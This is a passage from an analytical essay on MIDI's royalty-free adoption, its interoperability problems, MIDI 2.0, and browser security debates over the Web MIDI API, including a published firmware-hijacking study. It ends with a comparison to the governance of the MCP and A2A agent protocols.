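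Manufacturers also paid no royalties. The five companies offered the specification to the rest of the industry, in Moog's words, "at no charge and with no strings attached". Daley (2013), in *Off The Record*, thinks a licence fee might have crippled MIDI and would certainly have delayed it. Nobody can test that, but it's plausible, because a fee would have raised the cost of joining and meant paying a competitor for every instrument sold.

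Giving an interface away doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, though. Sequential had already published the data format of an earlier interface, which connected its Prophet-5 synthesizer to a sequencer, and hoped that programmers would build on it, but none did. Jungleib blamed the design, which made a lot of unnecessary work for programmers by constantly sending the state of the whole keyboard, even when nothing had changed. The interface was also limited to one company's instruments, so it offered programmers a much smaller market than MIDI later would.

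Anyone could get the MIDI specification, but for most of MIDI's history the official version wasn't free to the public. In 1983 Sequential sold copies for $10 to cover printing and handling, and the IMA later sold them too. Electronics & Music Maker's *The MIDI 1.0 Specification* (1984) reprinted the full text, so readers could get it for the price of a magazine. Later Elliott, at Johns Hopkins University, posted a text version on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, after people in Holland and Western Australia asked for it. He told readers to order the official copy from the IMA if they wanted the diagrams.

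In 1996 the MMA gathered its documents into a single book of more than 300 pages and sold it for $60. It kept and enforced the copyright. In February 2016, when someone linked to a scanned copy in Mayfield's (2016) forum thread, *So where are the REAL specifications for MIDI?*, the MMA removed the link. That May, the association made the specification free to download, as reported in Harmony Central's *The MIDI Association Offers Free MIDI Spec* (2016). The MIDI Association (2016) asked only that people register as members, which was free. It did the same with the main MIDI 2.0 specifications in 2020, according to MusicRadar's *MIDI 2.0 specs now available to all*, though companies that wanted the development tools had to apply for membership.

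Free downloads came more than thirty years after manufacturers adopted MIDI, so they can't explain the adoption. The important thing in 1983 was that a manufacturer could get the complete specification without negotiating with anybody. Even $60 would have been trivial for a company designing a synthesizer. The price mattered more to hobbyists, one of whom complained in Mayfield's thread that it was too high.

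The early support of large companies probably mattered more than the price of the document. Anderton says smaller firms were astonished to see Roland and Yamaha agree, and asked themselves "who are we not to participate?" Their agreement made it much more likely that a firm adopting MIDI would have other companies' products to connect to.

They soon had products to sell as well. Moog surveyed manufacturers before the June 1983 NAMM show and found that Roland, Yamaha and Sequential would each show several MIDI instruments. Roland alone had two synthesizers, two electronic pianos, a sequencer and a drum machine. Yamaha had the DX7, which became one of the most successful early MIDI instruments. Every DX7 sold was one more instrument that other MIDI equipment could connect to, even if the buyer had chosen it only for its sound.

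Other companies were already adding MIDI to existing instruments, including Moog Music, Octave-Plateau and Digital Keyboards, which had an interface of its own. Size wasn't the only factor in how early a company adopted MIDI. Moog listed Korg, one of the five founders, among the companies that planned to release MIDI products later.

Musicians had been trying to connect keyboards since the days of pipe organs and harpsichords, and Jungleib described a whole industry that modified synthesizers so they could work together. This demand alone hadn't produced a digital standard. Jungleib thought the home computer, "more than anything else", had forced manufacturers to deal with compatibility. A musician could use a computer to record and edit several parts, display them as a score and print it, but programmers needed a common way to communicate with the instruments.

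The timing supports him. By mid-1983 Sequential was developing a MIDI card for the Commodore 64, a popular home computer, and Yamaha had written MIDI software for the Apple II. The better-known example, the Atari ST, came too late to explain why manufacturers adopted MIDI. Atari released it in 1985 with built-in MIDI ports, which Anderton says it included because it couldn't manufacture its planned sound chip economically. An engineer suggested adding a MIDI port so that the computer could play an external MIDI instrument instead, and plenty of those were available by then.

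### Agreeing only on what was common

Manufacturers could also adopt MIDI without making their instruments alike. Moog explained that synthesizers all had the same kind of keyboard, so agreeing on a number for middle C was easy. Their other controls had little in common. One company's synthesizer might shape the volume of a note in four stages and another's in two, and filters could differ even between two models from the same brand. Agreeing on a single set of controls would have taken a long time and removed some of the differences that companies were selling.

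The specification let manufacturers choose their own codes for these controls, but required them to list the codes in the instruction manual. It also reserved System Exclusive messages for functions it didn't define. A Yamaha message of this kind starts with the byte F0 and Yamaha's number, 43 in hexadecimal, and ends with the byte F7, so a Roland synthesizer can skip everything in between.

A DX7 could therefore play notes from a Roland keyboard while Yamaha kept control over how the DX7's sounds were stored and edited. Yamaha could add a feature without asking its rivals, and they didn't have to copy it. This made the standard less threatening to a company with distinctive instruments, since a player still had to buy a DX7 to get everything it could do.

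The disadvantage is that software still has to handle anything the companies left out of MIDI separately for each design. MIDI gave musicians a common way to play each other's instruments but not to program them, so a program that edits sounds needs different code for each design of synthesizer. If ten software companies each want to support thirty designs, they have to write 300 pieces of code between them.

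### Who paid for a bad port

MIDI left each manufacturer responsible for its own implementation, and this worked tolerably well because a company that implemented it badly suffered most of the consequences. It had paid for the port, but its customers couldn't make full use of the other instruments on the market. *Keyboard* wrote in June 1984 that players could get frustrated enough to want to put their new instrument in a shoebox and send it back marked "unacceptable".

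Some of the harm from a faulty instrument did fall on other companies and their customers. A fault might appear only when a player connected two instruments, and the player could easily blame the wrong one. But the result was usually a wrong note or an ugly sound, which the player heard immediately. The player could then unplug the instrument, return it or buy the next one from a competitor, so the manufacturer had a good reason to fix the problem.

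## What did MIDI's voluntary governance leave unsolved?

Customers could punish a manufacturer for a bad MIDI port only after the product had gone on sale. The associations had no power to test products beforehand, and they couldn't make anyone move to a better version of the standard. The lack of testing caused trouble within months, and a better version didn't arrive until 2020.

### Valid messages, wrong notes

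In *MIDI Theory and Practice*, the British keyboard consultant Hill (1984) reported problems when he connected instruments from different companies in the spring of 1984. When he linked an early Yamaha DX9 to a Prophet-600, the DX9 missed the messages that end a note, so every note droned on. An early DX7 could send velocity (how hard the player struck each key) to a Sequential Prophet T8, but it ignored the velocity that the T8 sent back. A later DX7 worked with the T8 immediately.

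Yamaha had changed its MIDI implementation several times without always announcing it, and buyers couldn't reliably tell from the serial number which version they had. But by March 1984, less than a year after the DX7's launch, Yamaha had brought all its MIDI instruments into line with other companies' products. Hill thought local dealers should be able to update older instruments.

Other problems were harder to fix because the instruments involved all followed the standard, so a test that checked only whether each message was valid would have passed them. MIDI velocity goes up to 127, but the DX7's keyboard only went up to about 100, however hard the player struck it. The DX7 sounded fine when played from its own keyboard, but when another company's keyboard sent it higher values, the MIDI Association says that the sound "could get pretty nasty". A musician using a DX7 to play another synthesizer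 couldn't reach that synthesizer's loudest notes.

Arpeggiators, which play the notes of a held chord one after another, caused similar confusion. Some instruments sent the held chord, and others sent the separate notes. Either choice was reasonable, but a second synthesizer would play a chord in one case and a run of notes in the other.

Manufacturers could also choose to support very little of MIDI. Electronics & Music Maker's *Editorial* (1984) complained that many synthesizers ignored incoming velocity just because their own keyboards couldn't sense it. About a dozen polyphonic keyboards had MIDI by then, but only Sequential's Six-Trak could play six channels with a different sound on each. The magazine blamed the software and suspected that some companies were holding features back. A musician who wanted four sounds at once might have to buy four synthesizers at £1,000 each.

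MIDI uses program numbers to select sounds, but instruments displayed these numbers differently and stored different sounds under them. The message carries a number from 0 to 127, which some instruments displayed as 1 to 128. According to Lennard (1989), in *The Small Print (Part 2)*, many Roland keyboards counted in eights, from 11 to 18, then 21 to 28, and so on up to 88. Program 21 on such a keyboard is the ninth, so MIDI sends it as 8. One receiving instrument might display this as program 8 and have a piano stored there, while another might display it as program 9 and have a trumpet.

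### Charts that nobody checked

The implementation charts of 1985 were supposed to reveal such problems in advance. The instructions, reproduced in IEEE Computer Society Press' *Instructions for MIDI Implementation Chart* (1995), describe a page with four columns. The first lists MIDI's functions, the second and third show whether the instrument transmits and recognises each one, and the fourth is for remarks. An "o" means yes and an "x" means no. Every chart should have the same size and number of lines, so a musician can lay one over another and compare the first instrument's "Transmitted" column with the second's "Recognized" column.

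This was useful when the charts were right. Korg's DW-8000 changed its volume when it received a volume message, but moving its own volume slider didn't send one. A player who hoped to fade out several synthesizers with that slider could learn this from the chart. Charts could also give ranges of values. Lennard's *The Small Print (Part 1)* (1989) gives the Korg M1's transmitted velocities as 10 to 127, while Casio's CZ-101 couldn't sense velocity and sent a constant value such as 64.

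But four years after the chart's introduction, Lennard found that many charts were muddled and some were "simply wrong". According to the Ensoniq Mirage's chart, players couldn't disconnect its keyboard from its internal sounds, which they often needed to do when recording with a computer. Yet a setting described in later manuals appeared to do this, and it seemed to exist in earlier versions too. The Alesis Quadraverb, an effects unit, came with no chart.

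Lennard regretted that there was no central authority with the power to check and correct the charts, especially after a company updated a product. The associations never set one up, consistent with the principle that manufacturers are responsible for their own products. A later version of the chart covers software as well as hardware, but the MIDI Association's *MIDI Implementation Chart version 2* page describes its use as optional.

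Even an accurate chart showed only which messages an instrument recognised, not what sounds they would produce. Two synthesizers could both have an "o" beside program changes and still play different sounds for the same program number.

### One number, one instrument

General MIDI, the associations' answer to that problem, became important once people started sharing MIDI files, which store a performance as a list of messages instead of recorded sound. The University of Nebraska's *General MIDI & MIDI Messages* explains that a composer who wrote a violin part could not know which number would call up a violin on other people's equipment.

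In 1991 the MMA and the JMSC agreed on a list of 128 instruments and sound effects. *Chapter Three*, part of an online textbook, gives the example of program 41, which is a violin on every General MIDI device. The MIDI message that selects the violin carries the number 40, because numbering in the message starts at zero.

General MIDI took away some of the freedom that had made MIDI easy to adopt, but only for products whose makers volunteered. The MIDI Association's *General MIDI* page says it was meant for broad use in the music, consumer and entertainment markets. The trade-off made sense for a computer sound card, whose buyers wanted files to play correctly, but less so for an expensive synthesizer, which musicians bought for sounds that other instruments didn't have.

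General MIDI's instrument list specified a violin but not how good it had to be, so a file could still sound well balanced on one device and poor on another. Roland also had its own system, GS. Lennard's *Raising The Standard* (1991) introduced both systems together and warned readers to prepare for two more abbreviations.

### Too slow for a violin

MIDI's technical limits were also known early. In a June 1984 interview, which the MIDI Association reprints, *Keyboard* was already asking what a "MIDI 2.0" would do to existing instruments. The software consultant Ralph Phraner suggested that the most capable device could check whether the others could run at a million bits per second. They would switch to that speed if they all supported it, and otherwise stay at 31,250. Older instruments would keep working, and newer ones would run faster as people replaced their equipment.

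This plan was sensible, but it required the instruments to reply, and a MIDI cable carries messages in only one direction. Without a second cable for replies, a keyboard can't detect what is at the other end or whether its messages have arrived.

Another limit was that controls had only 128 steps, so a player who slowly opens a filter can hear the sound jump. For some controls, the 1983 specification already offered a workaround that combined two seven-bit values into one 14-bit value. This gives 16,384 steps but takes extra messages on an already slow cable.

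The most detailed criticism came from F. Richard Moore, a computer music researcher at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Dysfunctions of MIDI* (1988), he agreed that people can't reliably tell which of two sounds came first when they start less than about 30 milliseconds apart. But much smaller gaps still affect what they hear. Pairs of clicks one, two and then three milliseconds apart sound like a series of different pitches, and the first moments of a note help listeners recognise the instrument. So when MIDI spreads the notes of a chord over several milliseconds, it can change the chord's tone even if nobody notices the delay.

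The delay also varies unpredictably by a few milliseconds, so players can't learn to adjust to it the way a pianist gets used to a heavy keyboard. Moore described this as a loss of "control intimacy", a close connection between what performers do and what they hear.

Moore thought that MIDI was particularly bad at representing instruments such as the violin. Pressing a piano key is a single event, but a violinist can change a note's pitch continuously. Moore imagined a violinist playing a note at 1,000 Hz (cycles per second) with a wide vibrato, ten times a second. The pitch would move from 6 per cent below the note to 6 per cent above it, a range of 120 Hz, in a twentieth of a second. If the instrument reported every change of 1 Hz, using 12 bits for each measurement, it would need:

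120 ÷ 0.05 = 2,400 measurements per second

2,400 × 12 = 28,800 bits per second

One note on one string needs nearly the full speed of the cable, even without any data about the bow. In practice MIDI can't carry even this much, because a pitch-bend message takes at least two bytes. The cable carries 3,125 bytes per second, so it can send at most about 1,560 of these messages per second.

Moore's figure is probably too high. The same paper notes that a thousand values per second can describe variations of up to about 500 Hz, and a vibrato of 10 Hz is far slower than that. A synthesizer that smoothed the pitch between messages could manage with far fewer than 2,400. Moore also gave a milder overall estimate, that MIDI was perhaps three or four times too slow for keyboard melodies played one note at a time. For the busiest moments, Moore estimated that it was between ten and a thousand times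 too slow if a performer was to control a synthesizer as directly as a violinist controls a string.

Manufacturers got around this by storing complicated changes inside the synthesizer and letting a key press trigger them. Moore found the results rich but repetitive, since the musician could alter them only slightly during a performance. Most synthesizer buyers played keyboards, and MIDI suited them well enough, so manufacturers had little commercial reason to start again for violinists and guitarists. As late as 2013, Daley called stringed instruments the biggest challenge in adapting MIDI.

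### The alternatives

Two alternatives came from the University of California, Berkeley. The first was ZIPI, which researchers developed with the instrument company Zeta and published in 1994. It would have run at 250,000 bits per second or more, at least eight times MIDI's speed, and it let a musician control each note separately. ZIPI was an attempt to fix the problems that Moore described, but no company sold a ZIPI instrument. A manufacturer would have had to add a second port that connected to none of its customers' equipment, almost all of which already had MIDI.

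Open Sound Control, which Berkeley researchers introduced in 1997, did better because it runs over ordinary computer networks and needed no new port. Its messages use readable addresses such as `/synth/filter/cutoff` with high-resolution numbers. It has remained in use in research, art installations and experimental music software.

Open Sound Control doesn't specify what addresses programs should use for their controls. One program may call a control `/filter/cutoff` and another `/voice1/brightness`, so somebody has to match them up before the programs can work together. MCP similarly leaves the names of tools open. This flexibility suits a programmer building a particular system, but a musician buying equipment wants middle C on one company's keyboard to play middle C on another company's synthesizer, which MIDI already provided.

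Meanwhile, MIDI kept improving in small ways, and each improvement made a replacement less urgent. Manufacturers started sending its messages over USB, which removed much of the speed problem, and later over Bluetooth. An extension called MIDI Polyphonic Expression gave each note its own channel, so a player could bend one note of a chord without bending the rest. It used up most of the 16 channels, but it worked with the existing messages.

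An opinion piece in Sound On Sound said that many musicians were abandoning hardware because it couldn't communicate with their computers fast enough. It asked manufacturers to revise the MIDI standard before software companies split the market with competing formats.

### MIDI 2.0

In July 2013, Daley expected the MMA to announce the finished version of HD MIDI, a successor to MIDI with higher speeds, finer control and automatic discovery of other devices. In 2020, the associations adopted MIDI 2.0, which had much the same aims. Microsoft's *Making music with MIDI just got a real boost in Windows 11* (2026) says that further changes followed in 2022 and 2023, partly on the recommendation of Microsoft and other members.

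MIDI 2.0 devices can send messages in both directions, describe themselves and agree on how to communicate, much as Phraner had proposed 36 years earlier. Velocity now has 65,536 possible values (16 bits) instead of 128 (seven bits). Players can also adjust individual notes without giving each one a separate channel.

By 2026 the main operating systems supported MIDI 2.0. Apple added it to macOS in 2020, and Android and Linux followed by 2023. Windows, though widely used for making music, was last. Microsoft announced general availability on 17 February 2026 and turned on support in stages.

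Support in instruments is patchier. Microsoft names the Yamaha Montage M and MODX, Roland's A-88 mk2, Waldorf's Quantum and Iridium and Studiologic's SL mk2, and says there are more. That is a short list for a standard in its sixth year, given that nearly every manufacturer adopted the original within a few years. Windows translates between MIDI 1.0 and 2.0, so any music program can use these instruments, but programs written for MIDI 1.0 receive less detailed values. Developers have to update their programs with Microsoft's new tools to get the full detail.

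The slow adoption of MIDI 2.0 makes sense because it improves a connection that already works, whereas the original MIDI gave customers one they had never had. The improvement also requires equipment at both ends to support MIDI 2.0. The associations couldn't set a date for switching off MIDI 1.0, and their members probably wouldn't have wanted one.

MIDI certification has changed less than the technology. Developers can test their own MIDI 2.0 products, and MIDI Association members can license a logo. But an instrument doesn't need approval from an independent laboratory before it goes on sale, so the testing that the IMA planned in 1983 still isn't compulsory.

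### What stability was worth

The best defence of this record is that old instruments still work. The forum thread *Multiply note volume* describes using a DX7 as the keyboard for a Zynthian, a modern open-source synthesizer. The DX7's velocity still stops at 100, so the poster asks how to multiply every value by 1.27, and another user suggests a small program to do this. Replacing MIDI with a faster protocol in 1990 might have pleased Moore, but it could also have left that DX7 with nothing to connect to.

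However, the MIDI standard can't guarantee that an instrument will keep working when the software it depends on changes. Microsoft's *Windows MIDI Services 2026 release* (2026) lists several old Hercules DJ controllers that don't work with the new Windows system. Their drivers, the software that connects them to the computer, use DirectMusic, a Microsoft system the company had declared obsolete about 20 years earlier. Microsoft promised to let users go back to the old MIDI software from the end of June, but didn't promise to keep that option permanently. In the comments, a DJ with a different controller described spending two days reinstalling everything and being nervous about performing with the computer.

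MIDI could also manage without a testing laboratory because musicians could do much of the testing themselves. Hill advised people to take their own keyboard to the shop and connect it to whatever they wanted to buy, because the shop's keyboard might have a different version of the software even if it was the same model. He still thought the safest choice was to buy everything from one manufacturer, although MIDI was meant to connect instruments from different manufacturers. But he had also played two Yamahas, a Roland and a Prophet-600 from a single Six-Trak, and he would have heard immediately if one of them had failed to respond.

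## What happened when web pages were allowed to send MIDI messages?

MIDI 1.0 has no authentication, so an instrument cannot check who sent a message and obeys any valid one that reaches it on its channel. Its security depends on the musician choosing the machine that controls the instruments, such as one Six-Trak playing four synthesizers. This was reasonable in 1983, when the sender was at the other end of a cable somebody had plugged in.

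Computers weakened the assumption a little, because any program could use the computer's MIDI ports, but the user had at least installed the program. In 2012 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, began drafting a way for web pages to use the ports too. People open web pages all day without deciding whether to trust them.

### Middle C from a website

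The Web MIDI API is a set of functions that the code in a web page can call. The page first asks the browser for access. If the browser agrees, the page gets a list of the computer's MIDI ports, with their names and manufacturers, and can listen to them or send messages to them. An example in W3C's *Web MIDI API* (2012) plays a note with this line:

```js
output.send( [0x90, 60, 0x7f] );
```

A web page can send an instrument the same three bytes that a keyboard sends when somebody hits middle C as hard as possible. The browser checks that the message is valid MIDI and passes it on, and the instrument has no way to detect that it came from a website.

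Web access to MIDI is useful to musicians. A site that teaches the piano can follow which keys a student presses, and a manufacturer can offer an editor for its synthesizer without asking customers to install anything. When Google proposed turning on the Web MIDI API in Chrome, Baheux (2015) reported in *Intent to Ship* that Yamaha and visitors to that year's NAMM show were enthusiastic.

### What a page could do

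One worry was fingerprinting, or recognising a visitor by the distinctive features of their equipment. W3C thought the risk was small because few people have many MIDI devices. According to the bug report *Deny MIDI access if there are no MIDI devices connected*, Mozilla later found that only about 3 per cent of people testing early versions of its Firefox browser on Windows and Mac had a MIDI device, not counting a synthesizer built into Windows.

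A site learns almost nothing about the 97 per cent of visitors who have no MIDI device, but finding one puts a visitor in a group that includes only one person in 33. If one in fifty of those people owned the same model, its name would narrow the group to about one person in 1,700. Toyoshima (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, said that some ads called the function just to collect this kind of information. Requests for MIDI access may have appeared on as many as 0.1 per cent of page loads in Chrome, while use of a connected device was about 0.001 per cent.

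Flawed software on the user's computer was another worry. In December 2012 Chris Wilson of Google, one of the specification's editors, argued against prompting users by default (Wilson, 2012). He pointed out that Java had long given programs MIDI access without asking, and he expected attacks to be very rare and to depend on particular equipment. The next day, Bomers (2012) replied in *Define a security model for requesting access to the MIDIAccess interface* that Java's open access had always bothered him. He wrote that MIDI messages often go straight to drivers that run in the core of the operating system, that there were "many BAD drivers around", and that an attacker who found the right bug could at least crash something.

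Bomers had a point. Chrome's developers later hid Windows' built-in synthesizer from web pages because it couldn't safely handle hostile messages. Bobby Holley of Mozilla wrote in *Blocklist builtin Windows MIDI device* that Chrome's developers had relied more on MIDI devices being rare than on them being safe.

The most serious objection was that a page could permanently alter a device. Each manufacturer defines the content of its System Exclusive messages, which many instruments use to back up sounds or install new firmware, the software that runs the device. The 2012 draft warned that a page might erase a sampler's recordings or copy them to the internet. W3C's *Web MIDI API* (2024) adds that a page might make a sampler record through an attached microphone, though only briefly and on certain models.

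Firmware updates are worse, because new firmware can make a device act as a different kind of device. *Peripheral Instinct* (Trampert, Hetterich et al., 2025) demonstrated the problem on the Launchpad MK2, a grid of buttons popular in music production. One System Exclusive message puts the Launchpad into update mode, and further messages deliver the new firmware. The researchers worked out the format, altered the firmware and got the Launchpad to run their own code. They explain that because the Launchpad connects by USB, such code could make the computer recognize it as an ordinary typing keyboard. It could then type commands as if the user had entered them, outside the barriers that normally separate a web page from the rest of the computer. The altered firmware would remain on the Launchpad after the user closed the page.

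### Three browsers

Chrome was the first browser to let web pages send MIDI messages. Baheux's March 2015 proposal discussed compatibility at length but not security, and three reviewers approved it within a day. One of them said the risk should be low because the API was small. Web MIDI came out in Chrome 43 that May. Pages needed the user's permission to use System Exclusive messages but could send and receive ordinary ones without it.

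W3C reasoned that ordinary messages could do little harm. A web page could already play sounds, and W3C thought the worst a malicious page could do with short messages was to flash somebody's stage lights. W3C also saw no identifying data in the notes a page received. This overlooks that a musician working out a new song on the keyboard has reason to keep the notes private.

In January 2019 Toyoshima announced that Chrome would ask for permission for all MIDI access. A warning to developers gave the date as September 2019, but that month a developer wrote to ask why no prompt had appeared. Rahatekar (2023), in *PSA*, announced the change again for the second quarter of 2023. It then slipped to Chrome 118 and later to Chrome 121, partly because the engineers had trouble finishing it. In the same thread, a colleague gave the reason for the change as "drive-by access", meaning that a page could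 use people's instruments just because they had visited it. The prompt began to appear with Chrome 124 in 2024, nine years after the API, according to Chrome's developer notes.

Mozilla instead kept Web MIDI out of Firefox until it had an answer to the firmware problem. Its developers started work in 2015 and had a prototype in 2017. But *Request for Mozilla Position on an Emerging Web Specification*, an entry in Mozilla's public record of its views on web standards, calls "device firmware hijacking" the major obstacle. Holley (2022), in *Intent to ship*, explained that Web MIDI was safe only on sites the user trusted, but that people should be able to visit even untrustworthy sites safely.

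Holley's solution was to treat MIDI access like installing software, which people already understand requires some trust. Since Firefox 108, released in December 2022, when a site requests MIDI access, Firefox generates a small add-on that works only for that site and asks the user whether to install it. If no MIDI device is connected, Firefox refuses the request without asking the user. It waits a random time before refusing, so that the site can't easily infer from a quick refusal that there is no device.

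Apple has never put Web MIDI in Safari. In January 2013, a developer offered to add it to WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Proskuryakov objected in *Adding Web MIDI API support to WebCore* that a browser engine shouldn't have to support every device a computer might have. In June 2020, Apple listed Web MIDI among 16 features it had declined to implement because of fingerprinting, according to Slashdot's *Apple Declined To Implement 16 Web APIs in Safari*. WebKit's current statement cites "fingerprinting, security, and other concerns" and leaves open the possibility of adding the features if somebody solves these problems.

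Some web developers suspected Apple of having another motive. A critic quoted in *Is WebKit Sabotaging the Future of the Open Web?* (2020) argued that Apple was protecting its own financial interests, since weaker web pages make apps more attractive and Apple didn't allow other browser engines on the iPhone. Apple does let installed iPhone apps use MIDI, which fits both this suspicion and Holley's argument that installing software is the right moment to ask for trust. The security concerns were probably genuine, because Mozilla had no app store to protect and still held Web MIDI back for years over firmware, but Apple could also have had a commercial motive.

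### The browser makers' decision

None of this required a change to MIDI. The Launchpad lights its buttons when it receives ordinary note messages and replaces its firmware when it receives the right System Exclusive messages. Both kinds of message are valid MIDI, so the format checks that browsers perform can't stop an attack like Trampert's. The danger arose because anybody with a website could now send these messages, when previously only the owner of the cable could.

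The MIDI associations couldn't have solved this by themselves. In *Add more detail to security section* (2018), a W3C discussion that Wilson opened, a participant reported that the MMA had sorted MIDI messages into five classes and considered only manufacturers' own System Exclusive messages potentially harmful. But the MMA had no way to block those messages. An instrument couldn't block them by sender either, because MIDI messages don't include the sender's identity. Only the browser could identify the website trying to send a message, and it could refuse to pass any message on.

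W3C didn't make the decision either. Its 2012 draft let browsers ask the user but didn't require it, and its 2024 draft says they "SHOULD" ask, not that they "MUST". Under the 2024 procedure for handling access requests, a browser can refuse or agree before it reaches the instruction to ask the user. So Chrome could let every site send notes for nine years, and Firefox could require an add-on, without either browser breaking the specification.

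Google's procedures show the same division. Chris Harrelson is one of the API owners, who approve new web features for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. When the Chrome team planned its wider prompt, he wrote in *Permissions prompt for Web Midi API* (2023) that rules restricting access to a feature were "outside the scope of the API owners". Those rules were the browser's policy. In 2024 the W3C group noted in Wilson's discussion that its specification had to describe every known security problem before it could advance, but didn't have to solve them all.

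This arrangement protected people, but how much depended on their browser. In 2021, any website open in Chrome could play a musician's connected synthesizer, while Safari didn't let any website do so. Musicians had no more say in this than they'd had in the MMA. They could change browsers, and several asked for Web MIDI in WebKit's bug tracker, where one suggested that Apple support it without System Exclusive messages. Apple still hasn't added Web MIDI.

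### Block or Allow

Chrome now asks whether a site may "control and reprogram your MIDI devices", and the user can choose Block or Allow. Google combined two permissions into one, so the wording is the same whether the site wants to replace a synthesizer's firmware or only to detect which notes a student plays. A student must therefore grant permission to reprogram the piano just to take a lesson. After a few harmless requests like this, people will reasonably conclude that the word "reprogram" doesn't mean much.

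The prompt also leaves out the worst risk. Google's *Give sites permission to MIDI devices in Chrome* warns that a site may be able to update a device's firmware, but few people will read this help page before they click. The page also doesn't explain that a device with altered firmware might attack the computer. To understand what they are being asked to allow, users would need to know whether their model accepts firmware over MIDI and whether it checks where the firmware came from. Trampert and colleagues had to take apart the Launchpad's update files to find out.

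The permission a user grants by clicking Allow also lasts longer than they may expect. The browser saves the answer, so the site can use the devices on later visits without asking again, and an attacker who breaks into that site can use them too. Trampert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used a browser game to persuade up to 95 per cent of users to grant permissions. Olejnik, writing about browser permissions in general, says that people tire of repeated requests and that browsers rely on users to understand the risks.

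Mozilla's *Site Permission Add-ons* asks users whether they trust the website and really need what it offers, questions they are better able to answer. It also warns that a site could physically damage a device or make irreversible changes. This is clearer than Chrome's prompt, but users must still answer yes or no, and those who approve an honest site can't know whether somebody will later hack it.

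Trampert and colleagues suggest letting a site receive MIDI messages by default but requiring another permission, with a stronger warning, before it can send any. The piano student could then take a lesson without letting the site replace the instrument's firmware. But a site that lights up a Launchpad's buttons would still need permission to send, and the user would still have to judge whether it might send something harmful.

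The researchers' other suggestions don't depend on the user's judgment about a website. A device could accept only firmware cryptographically signed by its manufacturer and block downgrades to versions with known flaws. It could also require a button press on the device before an update, which a web page can't perform. Only manufacturers can build in these protections, and MIDI's associations have always left such decisions to them. These protections would also do little for instruments already in people's studios, and participants in the W3C discussion were mainly concerned about older devices.

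## Who controls MCP and A2A, and how does that compare with MIDI?

Five rival companies agreed on MIDI before anyone could buy a MIDI instrument. Anthropic developed MCP by itself and published it in November 2024, and other companies then decided whether to use it. In the founding announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams were having.

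### From one company to a foundation

The most important adopter was OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond write in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) that OpenAI began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. A developer who had written a server for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could then hope to reach ChatGPT's users with it too, much as a MIDI keyboard became more useful once both Roland and Yamaha put MIDI ports on their instruments. By December, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and several programming tools also supported MCP.

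In July 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project published its first formal rules for making decisions. On 9 December, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund inside the Linux Foundation with its own members, dues and board. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how a project works, and the payments company Block donated goose, an agent that runs on the user's computer.

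Google gave up ownership of A2A sooner. It announced the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as co-founders of the project. Google said this would keep the protocol "vendor-agnostic and community-driven". In August IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A so the two didn't have to compete. The first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026.

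A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). This was a smaller change than Google's donation of the protocol, because the Linux Foundation already hosted A2A and only moved it into its specialised fund for agents. In Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the AAIF's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, argued that companies want everything their agents depend on to be open, not just one protocol.

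### Servers, downloads and supporters

MCP has spread quickly, but the published figures count different things. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports more than 110 million downloads of MCP developer kits a month in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads had passed 400 million by late July, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because many companies' systems fetch a fresh copy automatically whenever they rebuild a program. The growth is more informative than the total, although more frequent rebuilding could explain some of it.

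Counts of servers vary even more. The AAIF reported more than 10,000 published MCP servers in its founding announcement in December 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite Stein's count of over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026. The number is unlikely to have grown sevenfold in two months, so most of the difference probably comes from what each source counted. A potential server may also have no users.

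Bucknall and colleagues point out that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts, while MCP took 15 months. This comparison makes MCP's growth look more impressive than it was, because an internet host was a whole computer, often shared by many people, whereas an MCP server is a small program, and one laptop can run several.

A2A's adoption is usually measured by the number of organisations that support it, which rose from more than 50 in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). A company can support a protocol publicly without using it much, so the named examples are better evidence of use. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting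 WeChat to such assistants so that users can ask them to send a message or start a video call. Google, Microsoft and AWS have all added A2A to their cloud services. But the announcements don't include how many agents use A2A or how many tasks they exchange, so its use is hard to compare with MCP's.

### Two people with a veto

David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky are the lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Either can veto any decision about the protocol, and they appoint and remove the six core maintainers, who rank just below them. The lead maintainers serve for life, and MCP's governance page calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old half-joking title among programmers.

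Lead maintainers serve "for life", which means they have no fixed term, but they can still leave. Soria Parra, who works for Anthropic, invented MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers, who no longer has a leading role. In April 2026, Soria Parra announced on the MCP blog that Delimarsky would become a second lead maintainer and Clare Liguori of AWS would join the core maintainers.

Anyone who wants to change MCP has to write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), find a maintainer to sponsor it, and revise it in response to public comments. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, then vote on it. Authors now submit proposals as files to the specification's public code repository, but MCP's contributor rules allow only project members to do this. Membership is free but requires two or three months of regular participation, at least one accepted contribution and the backing of existing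 members, so a newcomer probably needs a member's help to file a proposal.

An MCP proposal can move quickly if the core maintainers want it. SEP-2596, which created the twelve-month rule for removing features, grew out of a maintainers' meeting in New York on 31 March 2026. According to the proposal, large companies complained there about having to support old versions indefinitely, which they called "corrosive tech debt". The core maintainers agreed on the principle the next day, and the rule came out with the July release.

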